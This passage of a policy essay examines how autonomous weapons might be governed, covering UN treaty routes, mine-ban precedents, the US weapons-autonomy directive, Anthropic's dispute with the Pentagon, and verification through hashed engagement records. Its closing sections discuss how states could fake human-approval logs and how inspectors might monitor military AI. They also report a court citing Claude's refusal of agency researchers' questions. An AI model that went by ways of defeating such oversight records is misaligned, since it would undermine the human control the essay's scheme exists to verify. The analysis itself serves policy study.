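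If a single state blocked a finished CCW draft in 2028, supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could take it to the UN General Assembly. On important questions, the Assembly needs a two-thirds majority of members present and voting for or against. If all 193 members voted, that would be 129. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument, so if all of them have a vote in the Assembly and hold to their position, they could adopt a treaty even if every other state voted against it. In practice, many states would abstain, which would lower the number required.

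Winning enough votes would therefore be less of an obstacle than persuading the United States, Russia and Israel to join, since all three oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States had voted for the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. A General Assembly vote could open a treaty on autonomous weapons for signature next year or in 2028, but these states could still refuse to sign it.

### Whether a treaty works without the main military powers

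Campaigners often answer that such a treaty would change the behaviour even of states that did not join. Their best example is the landmine ban. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, yet legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended, and members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. The United States has hardly used them since 1991. According to the Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners, recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013.

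The treaty did not cause all of this. The United States had suspended exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty. Casualties also depend on how many wars are being fought and how much land has been cleared. States are more likely to ban weapons that they already value less, so use might have fallen without the treaty.

Restraint has been weaker in wars that governments considered vital. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines although it belongs to the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared a Russian attack. Recorded casualties had risen again to more than 6,000 by 2024.

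The cluster-munition ban has a similar record. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, said it would stop making cluster munitions, citing falling orders and the political climate. The stigma may therefore have affected a company in a country that had not joined the treaty. But in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine, and in 2025 Lithuania left the treaty.

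Membership can also change, so a treaty's first list of members is a poor guide to who will belong to it ten years later. China abstained when the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, then joined in 2020. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it but never ratified it, and in 2019 Trump announced that the country would not become a member.

The precedents support a limited version of the campaigners' claim. A treaty without the main military powers can reduce trade, discourage some manufacturers and make a weapon embarrassing to use when a state does not badly need it. That could slow the spread of autonomous weapons to smaller armed forces. Such a treaty would do less in a crisis between two major powers that both thought they needed to react quickly.

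Escalation is also a problem between two states. If 130 of the UN's 193 members joined a treaty, it would bind both sides in only about 45% of the possible pairs:

(130 × 129) ÷ (193 × 192) ≈ 0.45

States with dangerous neighbours have the most reason to stay out of a treaty, so the pairs of states most likely to fight would probably be over-represented among those it doesn't cover. A treaty might still affect some confrontations between such pairs through their allies. For instance, if Japan joined and the United States did not, their navies would have to agree on what an American autonomous vessel could do during a joint patrol.

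### What makes a declaration credible

Governments can adopt a political declaration faster than a treaty because parliaments do not have to approve it, but they can abandon it just as fast. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method is to "tie its hands" by making a public promise that, if broken, would lead other states to trust it less or voters at home to object.

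This works only if whoever makes the promise would lose more than they gain by breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. They also note that the people in government change, so one president's sincere promise is little evidence of what the next will do. Their argument concerns a much larger shift in power than a drone patrol would bring, but the turnover problem applies to both. The United States endorsed the REAIM documents in 2023 and 2024 and declined in 2026.

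A small promise may also be more credible, because a government would gain very little by breaking it. If a government pledged not to shine targeting lasers at foreign aircraft in peacetime, for example, even a modest loss of trust could be enough to deter it from breaking the pledge.

### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The best-documented national rules are American. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Its current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". It does not ban weapons that fire without a human order, although it is commonly believed to.

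A new autonomous weapon must normally pass a senior review twice. Before formal development begins, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its software, mission, targets or operating environment changes in a major way. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but lawyers must still examine the weapon.

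Several of the directive's other requirements would help prevent unintended battles. The armed forces must test weapons realistically against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Operators must have a clear way to switch functions off. These rules are more concrete than anything the CCW has adopted. Testing is limited, however, because American testers can only guess how a Chinese patrol drone's software would respond.

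The exemptions matter at least as much. A weapon supervised by an operator does not need the senior review if it defends a crewed ship or a base against a sudden attack and targets only objects, not people. The 2023 version added a similar exemption for supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles. In the example of the two patrol drones, the southern drone's automatic return fire might therefore be exempt if an operator was supervising it. The armed vessel that fired on a patrol boat it had wrongly classified as an attacker would be a harder case, because the boat had people on board.

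The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon. It would not cover an AI agent that broke into a foreign network or the software that recommended a strike to the admiral. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software chain that finds, selects and assigns targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would close much of this gap, but it might also require weapons reviews for a lot of ordinary planning software.

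#### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

The presidential memorandum gives some idea of the direction. It tells agencies to speed up their use of AI and says that military AI must be reliable and "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A system with a person on the loop could meet that standard without anyone approving an attack beforehand.

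In a letter to Hegseth that month, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version put weapons into service sooner, shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgement. A Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's process for approving weapons that need no further human action once activated.

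Other Pentagon documents point towards more autonomy. In April the armed forces revised their targeting doctrine without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the new doctrine foresees a move from systems in which people start each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, and warns of serious moral and legal problems. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

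Legal reviews of weapons are also getting faster. On 28 September Hegseth ordered that reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. These rules are sensible for a base under attack, but faster reviews leave less time to consider what a defensive weapon might do near a foreign patrol.

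Outsiders cannot see how strict the reviews are in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. A review whose results are secret gives a rival government little reassurance. Allies also use different tests. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that Britain uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", while 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at Geneva in September 2025.

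### Putting the rules into domestic law

A defence secretary can rewrite a directive without asking Congress, but a requirement set in law can be changed only by another law. Congress already requires the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09 and, each year, the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed going much further in the defence bill for 2027.

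*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the committee's text, which would write the existing senior review into law and require that people be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. Weapons would have to keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. This reporting could be particularly useful against escalation because it would cover false alarms that led to no shot.

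The text calls for the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology and is not opposed to autonomous weapons. The shorter House version required the Pentagon to update its directive and left more of the content to the department. Both chambers have to pass the same bill, and the president can veto it.

The Senate text would require the Pentagon's office for operational testing to make sure that these weapons work as expected, but Liang reports that the department's budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

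### Conditions set by AI suppliers

An AI company can limit by contract how an armed force uses its models. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Anthropic would not drop either limit, although it had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

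On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The government told military contractors to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a separate court.

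In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Her ruling gave the company no right to have its conditions accepted.

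On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law required a bad motive from the supplier, but the majority held that the second, passed in 2018, did not. The judges pointed to Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and to the company's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought that both laws required malice.

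By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not exclude the company from the rest of the federal government.

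Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Anthropic's exclusion from defence work was therefore still in force then.

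The Pentagon makes a serious argument that commanders need to know a system will work during an operation, and that elected governments rather than companies should decide how a country fights. This argument is strongest against a model that refuses without warning or a company that can switch it off, and weaker against a limit that both sides know about before signing a contract, because the buyer can use something else for that task.

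A buyer can also easily get around a supplier's conditions when several companies sell similar products. Patell and Guest mention Pentagon awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If each of four suppliers had an independent 50% chance of refusing a particular use, the chance that all four would refuse it is only about 6%. The government can also penalize refusal. Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy. That policy includes preventing any supplier from being able to disable a system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

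Even if Anthropic had won completely, its two limits would have addressed only part of the escalation problem. They did not stop commanders from using Claude for analysis and planning. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a report that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support the bombing of Iran in March, after the dispute had begun. The software that makes a patrol drone return fire may well come from a defence contractor and not use a large language model.

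### Checking a difference in software

Arms inspectors usually need something they can measure. Fujimoto and Benz cite the 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent measurement, because researchers cannot yet examine a model's internal workings and produce evidence about its behaviour that experts would generally accept.

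The difficulty is slightly different for autonomous weapons, because two drones can have identical hardware even if only one waits for an operator's approval before it fires. The step that makes it wait is probably ordinary code, which an engineer with full access could find and read. But a government will rarely give a rival that access, since the same code might reveal how to deceive or jam the drone. Even if inspectors did approve the software, the owner could load a different version the next day.

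Inspectors could look for physical clues instead. A drone with no radio receiver cannot be under remote control once it has taken off, and one with very little computing power probably cannot recognise complex targets by itself. But most modern military drones need radios to send back pictures and computers to navigate, so inspectors could not tell from this equipment whether those drones were used autonomously or under remote control.

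The older treaties partly avoided this problem because violations left evidence. A mine in the ground or an unexploded bomblet shows what somebody used, but a missile leaves the same wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target.

#### Proving that a person gave the order

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way round this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a paper for ICRAC. A state would have to be able to prove after any attack that a person had ordered it, but would not have to prove that its weapons are incapable of firing alone.

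The control station would record what the operator saw, the command to attack, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. Software would calculate a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Nobody can work out the record from the hash, so the state could keep the record secret and lodge only the hash, with the time, in tamper-proof storage that a treaty organisation could check. If another state later complained about an attack, the organisation could ask for the record and calculate the hash again. A match would show that nobody had changed the record since the hash was lodged.

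Suppose the navy in the first example claimed that an officer had ordered the vessel to fire on the patrol boat. Its claim would fail if it could not produce a record of the order, or if the record's hash was missing from the storage. The navy could not fabricate a record a week later, because the hash would have the wrong date.

The treaty organisation could also check attacks at random. If a state carried out 5% of its attacks without human approval, examining 20 of them would catch at least one such attack about 64% of the time, and examining 60 would do so about 95% of the time:

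1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64 and 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

This assumes that the organisation knows about every attack and that the state hands over whichever records the organisation picks. During a war, when most attacks would take place, a state would be very reluctant to disclose its attacks or hand over the records. Even from the number of hashes, an enemy might infer how intensively the state was fighting.

A matching hash also proves only that a record is unchanged, so it can't expose a record that was false from the start. A state could have software press the button and enter an officer's name, or feed the station an invented picture. Cheating would still be possible under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, but it would take more work, because the forgery would have to be ready at the moment of the attack and agree with whatever the victim's own radar had recorded.

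An inspector also could not tell directly from the records whether the operator had thought about the decision, but a long run of approvals given in about two seconds each would be good reason to doubt it.

Later proposals involve checking the machine itself. Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, suggests technical methods for inspecting military AI and for monitoring it continuously between inspections. In one general approach, a protected chip reports a hash of the software a weapon is running, so that inspectors could detect a change without reading the code. They would first have to agree that the original version was acceptable and trust that the weapon had no second computer. Reporting during a mission might also give away the weapon's position.

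Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that specialised AI chips should keep records that inspectors could use to check which large models the chips' owners had trained. This could support an agreement about the most powerful AI systems, which need thousands of such chips. It would be little help with patrol drones, since an armed force can use a few ordinary computers to train a program that recognises ships.

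States could start keeping engagement records without a treaty. The Senate committee's requirement to store target-selection data would give the US armed forces much of the necessary evidence. Foreign governments would have no right to see it, but an American president could choose to show it to them after an accidental shooting.
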